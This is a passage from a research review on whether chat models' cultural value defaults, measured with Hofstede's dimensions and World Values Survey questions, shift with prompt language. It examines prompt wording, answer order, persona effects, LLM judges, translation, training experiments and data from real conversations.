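| Five words replaced by synonyms | 58% | 58% | 55% | 31% |
| Question paraphrased | 53% | 61% | 44% | 15% |
| Answer options reversed | 69% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| Paraphrased and reversed | 24% | 44% | 39% | 10% |

The test is strict, since one different answer out of 25 counts as a failure. A model whose answers vary by chance will often fail even without any rewording, which probably explains much of the poor result for Llama 3.1 8B. Chance explains less of the result for Gemini and the large Llama, because larger models answered more consistently when a question was repeated. Even so, paraphrasing changed their answers to four or five questions in ten.

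A model can give the same answer almost every time a question is repeated but a different answer when the question is reworded, because it calculates the probability of each possible answer from the exact text of the prompt. If "very important" has a probability of 95%, it will come up in nearly every run, but a paraphrase may give 95% to "rather important" instead. Repeating a question tests only one wording, so consistent answers can still be misleading.

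A study would need to find that scores differ more between languages than between paraphrases of the same question within each language to show that language itself matters. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used only one translation of each question per language, so their repeated runs cannot provide that comparison.

The order of the options also affects the answers. All nine models in Rupprecht and colleagues' study chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was 27% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 118% for Llama 3.3 70B and more than 2,000% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers call this a recency bias, after the tendency of people in spoken interviews to pick the last option they hear. But reversing the list also renumbered the options ("very important" went from 1 to 5, for example), so a preference for high numbers would produce the same result.

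Hofstede's formulas partly protect against such a bias because they subtract one answer from another, which cancels anything that raises both by the same amount. Comparisons that use World Values Survey answers directly lack this protection. A bias that is equally strong in every language would not change the differences between languages, but this experiment used English questions, so it cannot show whether the bias varies by language.

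Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of prompt format with the differences between countries. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four-point scales. Then they reversed the options, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

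The benchmark is strict. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a single changed answer exceeds it, while an average over hundreds of people shifts far less easily. But the benchmark is fair for the many studies that compare a single model's answers with country averages.

### Forced choices and free answers

A model may seem to have a preference only because the question offers no neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. *CDEval* and the dilemmas of Kharchenko and colleagues gave models no neutral option either, so their results may depend on the lack of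 one too.

In a less direct test, Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters for each of Hofstede's dimensions. The next table shows how far the ratings shifted when the researchers changed the format. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift (p < 0.05). The rows use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

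| Change of format | IDV | PDI | UAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.102* |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.069* | 0.046* | 0.043* |
| Answering as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.293* | 0.106 | 0.338* |
| Explaining the rating first or not | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.298 |

Khan and colleagues consider the change of role trivial, but a hiring manager and an applicant may have good reasons to prefer different letters. Power distance shifted least in three of the four rows, but this stability does not show that its scores are valid. In the questionnaire studies, power distance was also the dimension on which changing the language did least to bring models closer to human differences.

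The format can even determine whether prompting in a country's language seems to help. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. As the man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 when 10 meant "very important". When the scale was reversed so that 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which is equivalent to 3 on the original scale.

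The prompts were in English and the local language, and in four formats. The table shows the five models' average fit with German survey answers, calculated from their published scores. The scores come from ten World Values Survey questions and run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses.

| Format | English prompt | German prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer options | 69.2 | 63.4 | −5.8 |
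| Answer options reversed | 70.9 | 70.5 | −0.4 |
| Open question, "take a clear stance" | 60.4 | 71.9 | +11.4 |
| Open question, "feel free to express yourself" | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |

The models' answers fit Germans less well when prompted in German than in English if the questions kept their original options, but better if the questions were open. A single answer that moves from one end of its scale to the other changes a model's score by 10 points, so none of these differences is certain. Results in a second language would help, but most of the published survey figures for Bengali repeat the English ones, shifted by one column.

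Kabir and colleagues conclude that models fit cultures better when they can answer freely, but their results for Hofstede's dimensions support this only weakly. They rank a country's six scores against one another, although each dimension has its own unknown constant. They also count a correct ordering of three countries as statistically significant, although a random ordering would be correct one time in six. The open version also changes the question. It asks for an opinion on the claim that pleasant colleagues are "of utmost importance" to Germans, rather than how important such colleagues are to the respondent.

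A more recent experiment confirms that a model's multiple-choice and open-ended answers can disagree. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural value and then told them to take the other side. At some stages of training, a model no longer picked the requested option from a list but could still argue for it in its own words.

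### Who is answering

When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 "How important is leisure time in your life?" without a persona, it answered either 1 (very important) or 4 (not at all important). Its explanation for the 4 was that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure time. Averaging the two would give a middling answer that the model never gave. The other models switched in similar ways, and the Claude models and Gemini were more inclined to answer as an AI.

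This could seriously distort a study that uses bare prompts, such as the one by Masoud and colleagues, who averaged five runs. Suppose a model answered the question about time for personal or home life as a person in four runs, choosing 1, and as an AI in the fifth, choosing 4. Its individualism score would be 21 points lower than if it had chosen 1 in all five. If the switch happened more often in one language than in another, the resulting difference in scores would look cultural.

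This is why Rigouts Terryn and Bulté relied on prompts that ask for a human's reply and tell the model not to repeat that it is an AI. They therefore measured the answers a model gives on behalf of a generic human, which may differ from the values it expresses in advice. The models' answers about homosexuality showed that such answers are not accurate estimates of what people think, either. The "average person" in Luther and Brown's prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

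Some models often give no usable answer. The table shows the share of valid replies, meaning those that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté could interpret as a number on the scale. The last two columns are for the prompts that asked for a human's answer.

| Model | No persona | As a human | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 71% | Russian, 38% | Hindi, 100% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 75% | Farsi, 36% | Japanese, 92% |
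| GPT-4o | 87% | 90% | Farsi, 72% | English, 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 96% | Hindi, 88% | Five languages, 100% |

The other six models gave valid replies at least 98% of the time when they answered as a human. The models were least likely to answer the questions about how proud they were of their country and how justifiable abortion is. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté discarded a result only if all twelve runs had failed, so an average for GPT-4 in Farsi may be based on one or two replies.

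Refusals also depend on details of the prompt. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B refused or gave an invalid answer 40% of the time with the original options but 8% when they were reversed. On questions about elections, it failed to give a usable answer 91% of the time, perhaps because of content restrictions. The Qwen model in the eleven-language study answered every question.

Luther and Brown left Gemini out of their comparison of eight models because it often gave unrelated responses, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered almost everything in the eleven-language study. A model may therefore be missing from a comparison more because of the prompt or the version than because of the model itself.

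Open questions produce evasions instead of refusals. In Kabir and colleagues' study, about 5 to 7% of the open answers for Germany and the United States fitted none of the answer options, often because the model called religion or abortion a private matter. There were no such answers for Bangladesh or the Philippines. The researchers interpret the evasions as a real feature of secular societies that value self-expression. The evasions could also mean that the models associate tact about religion with Western respondents.

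### What the questions measure

Uncertainty avoidance is the least valid measure of a value in a chat model, because 62% of the weight in its formula falls on the questions about health and nervousness. It makes some sense to ask people these questions, because Hofstede found that countries where people reported more stress also tended to prefer firm rules. A model's answer about nervousness is not a report of stress, so it is not evidence that the model prefers firm rules.

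The answers to these two questions still change with the language. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data, the standard deviation across languages, divided by the mean, was 0.27 for the health question and 0.17 for the nervousness question. When English prompts named the countries, the figures were 0.18 and 0.07.

A dimension score can also depend on very few questions. Luther and Brown report that 10 of the 24 average answers varied by less than 1.05 steps across all their combinations of model and country, and that most of the differences on a dimension came from one or two of its questions. Uncertainty avoidance scores from two studies can therefore reflect different things. In Luther and Brown's study, the differences on this dimension came mainly from the question about whether employees may break company rules, while in the eleven-language study, the question about managers having precise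 answers varied most with the language.

Gerlach and Eriksson tested the 2013 questionnaire on people and found a related weakness. Its scales had poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions on the same scale did not correlate well. Hofstede expected them to correlate across countries, not across individuals. The equivalent test for a model would be whether its answers to the four individualism questions correlate across languages. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté have published all their data, so anyone could check this.

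Brendan McSweeney, the best-known critic of Hofstede's work, argued in 2002 that a survey of staff at one company, IBM, cannot reveal a national culture. Some of the samples were tiny, with 37 employees in the first survey in Pakistan and 70 in the second. McSweeney also objected that Hofstede assumed each country has a uniform culture, then treated differences between IBM offices as evidence of it.

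Hofstede replied the same year that well-matched samples were enough because he had measured differences between countries, and that other surveys and national statistics had confirmed many of these differences. He agreed that nations are imperfect units but considered them better than nothing, as they are often the only units with data. He added that the dimensions are constructs, not things that exist in the world, and are useful as long as they help to explain and predict behaviour.

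By that test, little evidence so far supports the scores of chat models. The scores would be better supported if a model with a higher individualism score in one language also gave more individualist advice in that language. GPT-4o's results hint at such a link, because it followed the human pattern comparatively well in both Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's questionnaire and Kharchenko and colleagues' dilemmas. But none of the studies described so far gave the same models both Hofstede's questionnaire and a set of dilemmas in several languages.

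A result on one dimension is weak evidence about the others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then tried to reproduce the groups from only a few. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to random, both in human data and in models' imitations of the countries. So a model that becomes more collectivist when prompted in Chinese has not necessarily moved closer to Chinese values overall.

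Distances from human scores can also make a model look more accurate than it is when a country's own scores are near the middle of the scale, as with Iran in Luther and Brown's comparison. This problem is probably common, because *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' scores for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. The study therefore also considers how far a model's scores for a country differ from the global average.

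Khan and colleagues are more critical of cultural prompting. When they told models to answer for a country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as human answers from different countries were from one another. Automatically optimised prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94. The first figure is suspiciously high. If countries typically vary by 0.114, two of them differ by about 0.16 on a question, so the models' average error would be nearly the whole scale. The second figure is more plausible, but it still means that the models imitated people from those countries poorly.

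### Translation

Official translations are useful for comparing a model with a country's respondents, but they can distort comparisons between prompt languages. For example, the World Values Survey's question about casual sex is narrower in German and Arabic than in English. Germans answered the German version, so a model should get the same version when its fit with Germans is being measured. But the narrower wording is a flaw in a test of whether German changes the model's answers, because the model is responding to a different question.

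This may inflate some of the apparent agreement between models and people. Of the 23 survey questions Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used for their correlations, the one about casual sex had the highest average correlation with human answers when only the language changed (0.62). Real differences in attitudes probably explain much of that correlation. But if the stricter wording makes both Germans and models more disapproving, their answers will agree more closely even if the model has learned nothing about German values. The Arabic version can't be compared with human answers because the survey did not ask the question in Egypt.

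To separate the effect of wording from that of language, researchers could translate the German question literally back into English and give the model both English versions. If the answers to the two English versions differ, the wording matters. If the answers to the literal English version and the German question differ, language probably plays a part.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found no official Dutch or Hindi version of Hofstede's questionnaire, so they used machine translations that volunteers corrected. They translated recurring phrases and answer scales only once per language and checked that the scales ran in the same order everywhere. This removes accidental differences between questions in one language, but a slightly skewed translation of "very important" would affect every question that uses it.

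### Models as judges

Free answers avoid some problems of multiple choice, but researchers have to turn them into numbers, usually with another model. Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4o to match open answers to the survey options. The first two authors checked 200 of these matches and agreed with about 96%. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled 100 answers, and its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

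These figures suggest that the scoring is reliable for clear answers. The disagreements were mainly about God, homosexuality and abortion, where replies were often hedged. GPT-4o readily scored such replies from 1 to 10, while the human checkers often found it hard to settle on a number. Scoring "it depends" as a 6 assigns the reply a position it did not express. Countries also differ most on these topics, so errors there matter more than errors on questions such as how important it is to have pleasant colleagues.

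Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may have learned the same associations. GPT-4o also judged its own answers as well as those of the other four models. A judge that is reliable in English may score politeness in Hindi or Japanese as deference. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this, so fluent speakers need to check a sample in each language. Another problem in Jeripity Venkata's study of advice is that the judges were given the user's country.

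### Controls for a sound study

Khan and colleagues recommend registering predictions in advance and asking critics to try to overturn the results. A study of prompt language also needs controls of its own:

- **Wording:** Use several paraphrases and independent translations of each question in every language, then compare the differences between languages with those within a language.
- **Answer order:** Present the options in both orders and average the results, as Dierking and colleagues did.
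- **Format:** Include a neutral option, and collect free answers to the same questions.
- **Persona:** Use the same persona in every language, or none, and count the answers given as an AI separately.
- **Missing answers:** Report refusals and invalid replies by model, language and question.
- **Individual questions:** Publish the answers to each question beside the dimension scores, so that readers can see whether one item drives the result.
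- **Judges:** Hide the user's country from the judges, and have fluent speakers check a sample of their ratings in each language.

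## Training studies of where the defaults come from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example replies. Preference training then rewards the kinds of reply that people or other models rate highly.

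A value default could arise at either stage. The table lists four possible sources and the pattern that each would produce across prompt languages.

| Possible source | How it would work | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of languages | Most of the text is English, so the model learns most of its attitudes from English writers | Answers lean towards English-speaking countries in every language, but less in models with a more even mix |
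| What people write in each language | Chinese texts might approve more of duty to parents, for example, and the model continues Chinese text in the same spirit | Differences between languages resemble those between the people who write in them |
| Transfer between languages | The model stores an idea such as family duty once and uses it in many languages | Answers are similar in all languages, and training in one language changes answers in others |
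| Post-training | Example replies or raters favour one kind of answer | Chat models have a narrower default than base models, in every language that post-training affects |

Tests of finished models can't easily show where the defaults come from. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that answers in all eleven languages resembled those of the same four countries, which could result from English text, transfer, post-training or all three. Comparing a model's answers before and after a change to its training gives better evidence.

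### Training on more text in one language

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 Chat, which was trained mainly on English, with AceGPT, a version that another team had trained further on Arabic and English. It also tested mT0-XXL, an unrelated model of the same size trained on a more even mix of languages.

The models answered 30 World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents, 303 from Egypt and 303 from the United States, matched by age, sex, class, education and marital status. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers close to the respondent's. They cover only the questions on which an Egyptian and the matching American gave different answers.

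| Model | Fit with Egyptians, English prompt | Fit with Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Fit with Americans, English prompt | Fit with Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

AceGPT's fit with Egyptians was about 5 points higher than Llama 2 Chat's in Arabic and 2 points lower in English. The extra training had a larger effect on the model's fit with Americans, which fell by 9 points in English and 11 in Arabic.

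A stricter score, which counts only exact matches, suggests that AceGPT had not simply become worse at the task. Averaged over both prompt languages, its fit with Egyptians on this score was 29.7, compared with 24.5 for Llama 2 Chat. AceGPT's fit with Americans was slightly lower, at 27.7, although AlKhamissi and colleagues write that every model fitted Americans better.

This comparison comes close to an experiment on language, but AceGPT's developers also chose material to suit Arabic-speaking users. The improvement could come from that material as much as from the language. The respondents' profiles also named a region, so the scores do not measure the models' default values.

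The results for mT0-XXL give little support to the idea that a more even mix of training languages makes a model reflect local values. It fitted Egyptians no better than Llama 2 Chat did, and it fitted Americans better in Arabic than in English. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) suggests the "curse of multilinguality" as a possible reason, meaning that a model of limited size may handle each language less well as it learns more of them. But mT0-XXL and Llama 2 differ in other ways besides their languages. AlKhamissi and colleagues call for more balanced pretraining, but they did not pretrain any models to test it.

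*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, comparing six models trained or fine-tuned for Indian users with six global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On one set of 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, the Indian models matched Indian opinion no better than the global ones did, and the average American respondent was closer to Indian opinion than any of the Indian models. The study also compared some of the Indian models with the global models they were built from, and found that the extra training had made the match worse in some cases.

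Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. This is plausible, since Hindi text may not express Indian views if much of it is translated, but it remains an inference. Testing it would require two models that differ only in how much writing by Indians they were trained on.

Models with better skills in a language do not reliably match local values better either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared Google's Gemma models and successive OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Gemma models with better language skills also fit local values better, but the OpenAI models showed no such link. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural fit better than its language skills did.

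Fine-tuning may raise a model's fit for reasons unrelated to values. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on World Values Survey answers. The base model then did better on cultural tasks, particularly for Arabic and Korean culture, but the instruction-tuned version did worse. Both versions gave far fewer invalid replies after training, so much of the base model's gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

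Masoud and colleagues compared the English version of Llama 2 Chat with one fine-tuned for conversation in Chinese. On a question about pride in one's nationality, the Chinese version answered "very proud" for Americans, Arabs and Chinese people. The English version answered "not very proud" for Americans and gave no answer for the other two.

The two versions also differed on how often Chinese people are happy. The English version answered "usually" and the Chinese version answered "never", which seems unlikely to be a value learned from Chinese writers. The comparison shows that two fine-tuned versions of one model can answer differently, but not that Chinese text moved the answers towards Chinese values. In Hofstede's questionnaire, pride counts towards long-term orientation and happiness towards indulgence, so these examples don't measure individualism, power distance or uncertainty avoidance.

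### Effects of one language on another

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tested whether training a model in one language changes the values it expresses in another. They fine-tuned separate copies of mT5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, in Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian. Each copy then completed 237 of the fill-in-the-blank survey statements from Arora and colleagues' early test, in 13 languages.

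The training texts were translations of the same passages from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. For example, the model copies trained in Korean and Russian were trained on the same Bible verses. This separates the effect of the language from that of the content. Other copies were trained on English news from the left-leaning *New Yorker*, the news agency Reuters and the right-leaning Fox News.

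Training on just 2,000 sentences changed many answers, including answers in languages not used in training. Bible and Quran passages changed 9% to 43% of the answers in a given test language, and Wikipedia and news text changed 7% to 35%. For a given test language, mostly the same answers changed whichever of the four languages the model was trained on, and only 14% of the changes occurred after training in just one of them.

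Training in one language did affect answers in others, but this is weak evidence that values transferred between languages. If training in Russian had brought Russian values into the German answers, training in Korean should have changed different answers or pushed them in a different direction. Instead, the direction of the changes depended mostly on the test language. The content of the training text didn't matter much either. Among the news sources, the neutral one, Reuters, tended to cause the most changes.

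A simpler explanation is that the model was nearly undecided on some questions, so any further training could change its answers to them. Choenni and colleagues suspect something similar. They also suggest that the model stores values separately for each language, because shared values should have changed in the same way in every language. They inferred this from its answers and did not observe it inside the model. Most of their analysis used the smallest mT5, with 300 million parameters and no training as an assistant, so a large chat model could behave differently.

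### English inside the model

Other researchers look for transfer in a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the output of a middle layer into words, as if the model had stopped there. For example, when Llama 2 translates a French word into Turkish, the English word may appear in the middle layers before the Turkish one. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes several such findings as signs of "English-thinking".

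The strength of this effect depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared measurement methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages. When translating between non-English languages, Llama 2 assigned high probability to English words. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, as the language-mix explanation predicts, since both models had more multilingual training.

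But a second method, which matches a middle layer to the language whose typical internal patterns it most resembles, found much less English in the same models. For Llama 3.1, converting the middle layers into words suggested English, while the second method already pointed to the language of the task. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things and that neither directly reveals a single internal language.

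Other studies suggest that sharing between languages is partial. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that words with little meaning of their own do not necessarily pass through English. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models work towards an answer in similar steps in every language, but their internal states are closest to English in languages with a lot of training text. If values follow the same pattern, defaults in German or Chinese should be closer to the English ones than defaults in languages with little text. Jeripity Venkata's advice scores, where only Hindi was far from English, would fit this, although the graders knew which users were Indian.

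*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) finds that larger models rely less on a space shared between languages and more on one specific to the prompt language, so their answers differ more from one language to another. This would suggest that the values they express also differ more between languages as models grow, but in Luther and Brown's study GPT-5 gave nearly the same answers in English and Chinese.

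These experiments concern translation, facts and reasoning, not values. A model could represent the Hindi word for "duty" much as it represents the English one and still have learned from Hindi writers when duty matters most. English-like processing also doesn't necessarily lead to American values. To test for a link, researchers would have to alter the English-like part of a model's internal state while it gives advice in Hindi and check whether the advice changes.

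### Fine-tuning and preferences

The clearest experimental evidence concerns post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models as they were trained from base models into assistants. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

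Fine-tuning the same base model on different conversations gave it different stances. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, that probability hardly changed, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The team infers that the neutrality comes from the GPT-3.5 replies in WildChat, which tend to be cautious.

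Preference training on a standard dataset changed the stances less because, according to Bhatia and colleagues, the preferred and rejected replies usually expressed similar values. When the team built a dataset in which the paired replies expressed different values, preference training could change a model's stances. Even with the standard data, though, one of the three methods raised support for climate action by 27 points, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The effect of preference training seems to depend on the method and topic.

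Dierking and colleagues tested how far training can shift a model along Hofstede's dimensions. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of each dimension, for example one towards individualism and another towards collectivism. They trained on about half of the questions in *CDEval* and tested on the rest, which included all the questions about work and family.

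The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 copies. The last column is for copies that received a short extra round of training in matching answers to values.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side when given no instructions | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
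| Recognised which answer matched each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The figure of 50% follows from the design, because the copies trained in opposite directions cancel out. The new default also appeared in free answers, where the average moved towards the trained side, from 4.0 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Most copies kept that default after the extra training, even though they could again follow instructions to take the other side. A model's default is therefore partly independent of its ability to imitate another culture, which may help explain why naming a country often changes a model's answers when changing the language does not.

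Another version of the experiment used preference data with conflicting labels. When 75% of the labels favoured one side, strong training made Llama choose that side 93% of the time, about as often as when all the labels agreed. With a 55% majority, Llama chose the majority side 70% of the time. Weak training produced little or no shift in either case. If most raters share a cultural background, preference training could turn a majority view into a nearly universal answer. However, the labels were artificial and commercial training combines many goals, so these percentages are weak evidence of how far real chat models have shifted.

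### Base models and chat models

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the versions of it that the Tulu 3 project released after each stage of post-training. Each model predicted the answers of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries from short English descriptions of the respondents. The table shows how widely each model's predictions varied within a country, relative to the real answers. A value of 1 means that both varied equally.

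| Version | Correct predictions | Variation, WEIRD countries | Variation, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, removed about half of the variation, and far more for countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia than for Germany or the United States. Later stages barely changed this. Bhatia and colleagues also found that the first stage had the largest effect.

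The base model may not have represented people any better than the fine-tuned model. Its predictions varied more than people's answers do and had a larger average error (1.12 points, compared with 0.93 after fine-tuning), so some of the variation was probably error. Random errors would also hide any difference between the two groups of countries. The prompt format differed between the two models, because a base model cannot take part in a chat. Post-training does not always create such a gap. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the two groups differed by at most 0.08.

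*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by David Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political tests, while their base models were comparatively neutral. But a base model that answers almost at random would also look neutral, so post-training may not have replaced one coherent set of views with another.

Ziaei used English prompts that described each respondent, so the results do not show whether post-training narrows a model's defaults in Hindi or Arabic. Running the same versions in several languages, without describing a respondent, would test that.

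### The developer's country

Negru and colleagues claim that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed, and consider post-training the most likely cause. They doubt that developers deliberately slant pretraining text on a large scale. But they compared only finished models and did not examine how any were trained, and the questionnaire studies found no sign that Chinese models default to Chinese values.

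Negru and colleagues' explanation of the exceptions makes their claim hard to test. Qwen's answers showed more acceptance of inequality, or higher power distance, than DeepSeek-R1's. They suggest that Qwen may reflect Confucian respect for authority, while DeepSeek may reflect socialist equality. Either a high or a low power distance score would then count as Chinese. They also mention a simpler possibility, that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind.

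The training experiments suggest that training data explains a model's defaults better than its developer's nationality does. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen both became mostly neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat and more supportive after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Developers in different countries who use similar web text and example replies could easily end up with similar defaults. Among the Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, even those from Indian companies, such as Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, did not default to Indian values.

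A developer's country could still affect a model's answers through the developer's choice of examples, raters and rules, especially on topics that the country's government regulates. To isolate that influence, researchers could give one base model to teams in two countries, have each team post-train it with its own examples and raters, and ask both versions the same questions in both countries' languages.

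## Studies of users and real conversations

Researchers write the questions in most tests of chat models, and nobody has to act on the answers. Records of real conversations better show what users receive, and experiments with people can show whether it affects them. Anthropic's data suggest that its model Claude uses a different tone in different languages even when users ask for similar things. In experiments, people keep much of the wording a model offers them, and a short chat can briefly change which values they put first. But none of the studies described here has measured harm to users from a model's default values changing with the prompt language.

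### Values in real conversations

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues sampled 700,000 anonymised conversations held on Claude's website during one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude models then named the values in each reply. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested treating it as a chance to learn, the label might be "professional growth".

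The resulting list had 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), none of which Hofstede's dimensions cover. Filial piety, or respect for one's parents, was one of many rare values. Researchers can use ten family dilemmas to show that a model's advice differs between languages, but they need usage data to measure how often people ask for such advice.

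The values Claude expressed depended heavily on the task and the user. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and when Claude supported values that a user had stated, it expressed one of the same values about a fifth of the time. A simple comparison of languages would therefore be misleading, because people who speak different languages may ask about different things. Suppose Claude is warm in 80% of its replies about personal problems and 20% of its replies about computer code, whatever the language. If half of the Hindi conversations and a fifth of the English ones are about personal problems, and the rest are about code, Claude will be warm in 50% of its Hindi replies and 32% of its English ones, even though the language itself has no effect.

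Huang and colleagues' main results are comparisons of tasks and users, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compares languages. It covers 309,815 conversations with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in 20 languages, about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. Claude marked each of 339 broad values as present or absent in each conversation, and the team derived four axes from the values that tended to appear together. They then compared the languages on these axes, controlling statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

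| Axis | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference (doing what the user wants) or caution (guarding against harm) | Arabic | English |
| Warmth (encouragement) or rigour (accuracy) | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth (explaining) or brevity (doing only what the user asked) | English | Arabic |
| Candour (admitting uncertainty) or execution (giving a polished answer) | Dutch | Indonesian |

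These axes differ from Hofstede's. Deference here means going along with the user rather than accepting a hierarchy, and caution means warning about risks rather than preferring rules. The pattern also does not follow Hofstede's country scores. English and Russian are both at the rigorous end, although the United States and Russia are more than 50 points apart on both individualism and power distance.

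The differences may still matter to users. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. But a single conversation is weak evidence of a language's average. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes together account for only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls.

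The controls probably don't remove the confound completely. Two requests for feedback on a business plan can get the same task label even if one comes from a student with an assignment and the other from someone about to invest their savings. Users who write more politely may also get warmer replies.

The labels may also be wrong, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned them. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, Hindi replies will look warmer than Hindi speakers find them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out remaining bias. Tests with translated dilemmas, unlike studies of real conversations, hold the request constant across languages, but the request is artificial.

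### Writing with a model's suggestions

The best-known experiment on users and culture is by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

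The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever these participants paused, the model suggested up to ten words to continue the sentence, and they could accept the suggestion by pressing a key or ignore it. The instructions to the model did not mention a country. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

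| Measure | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 53% | 42% |

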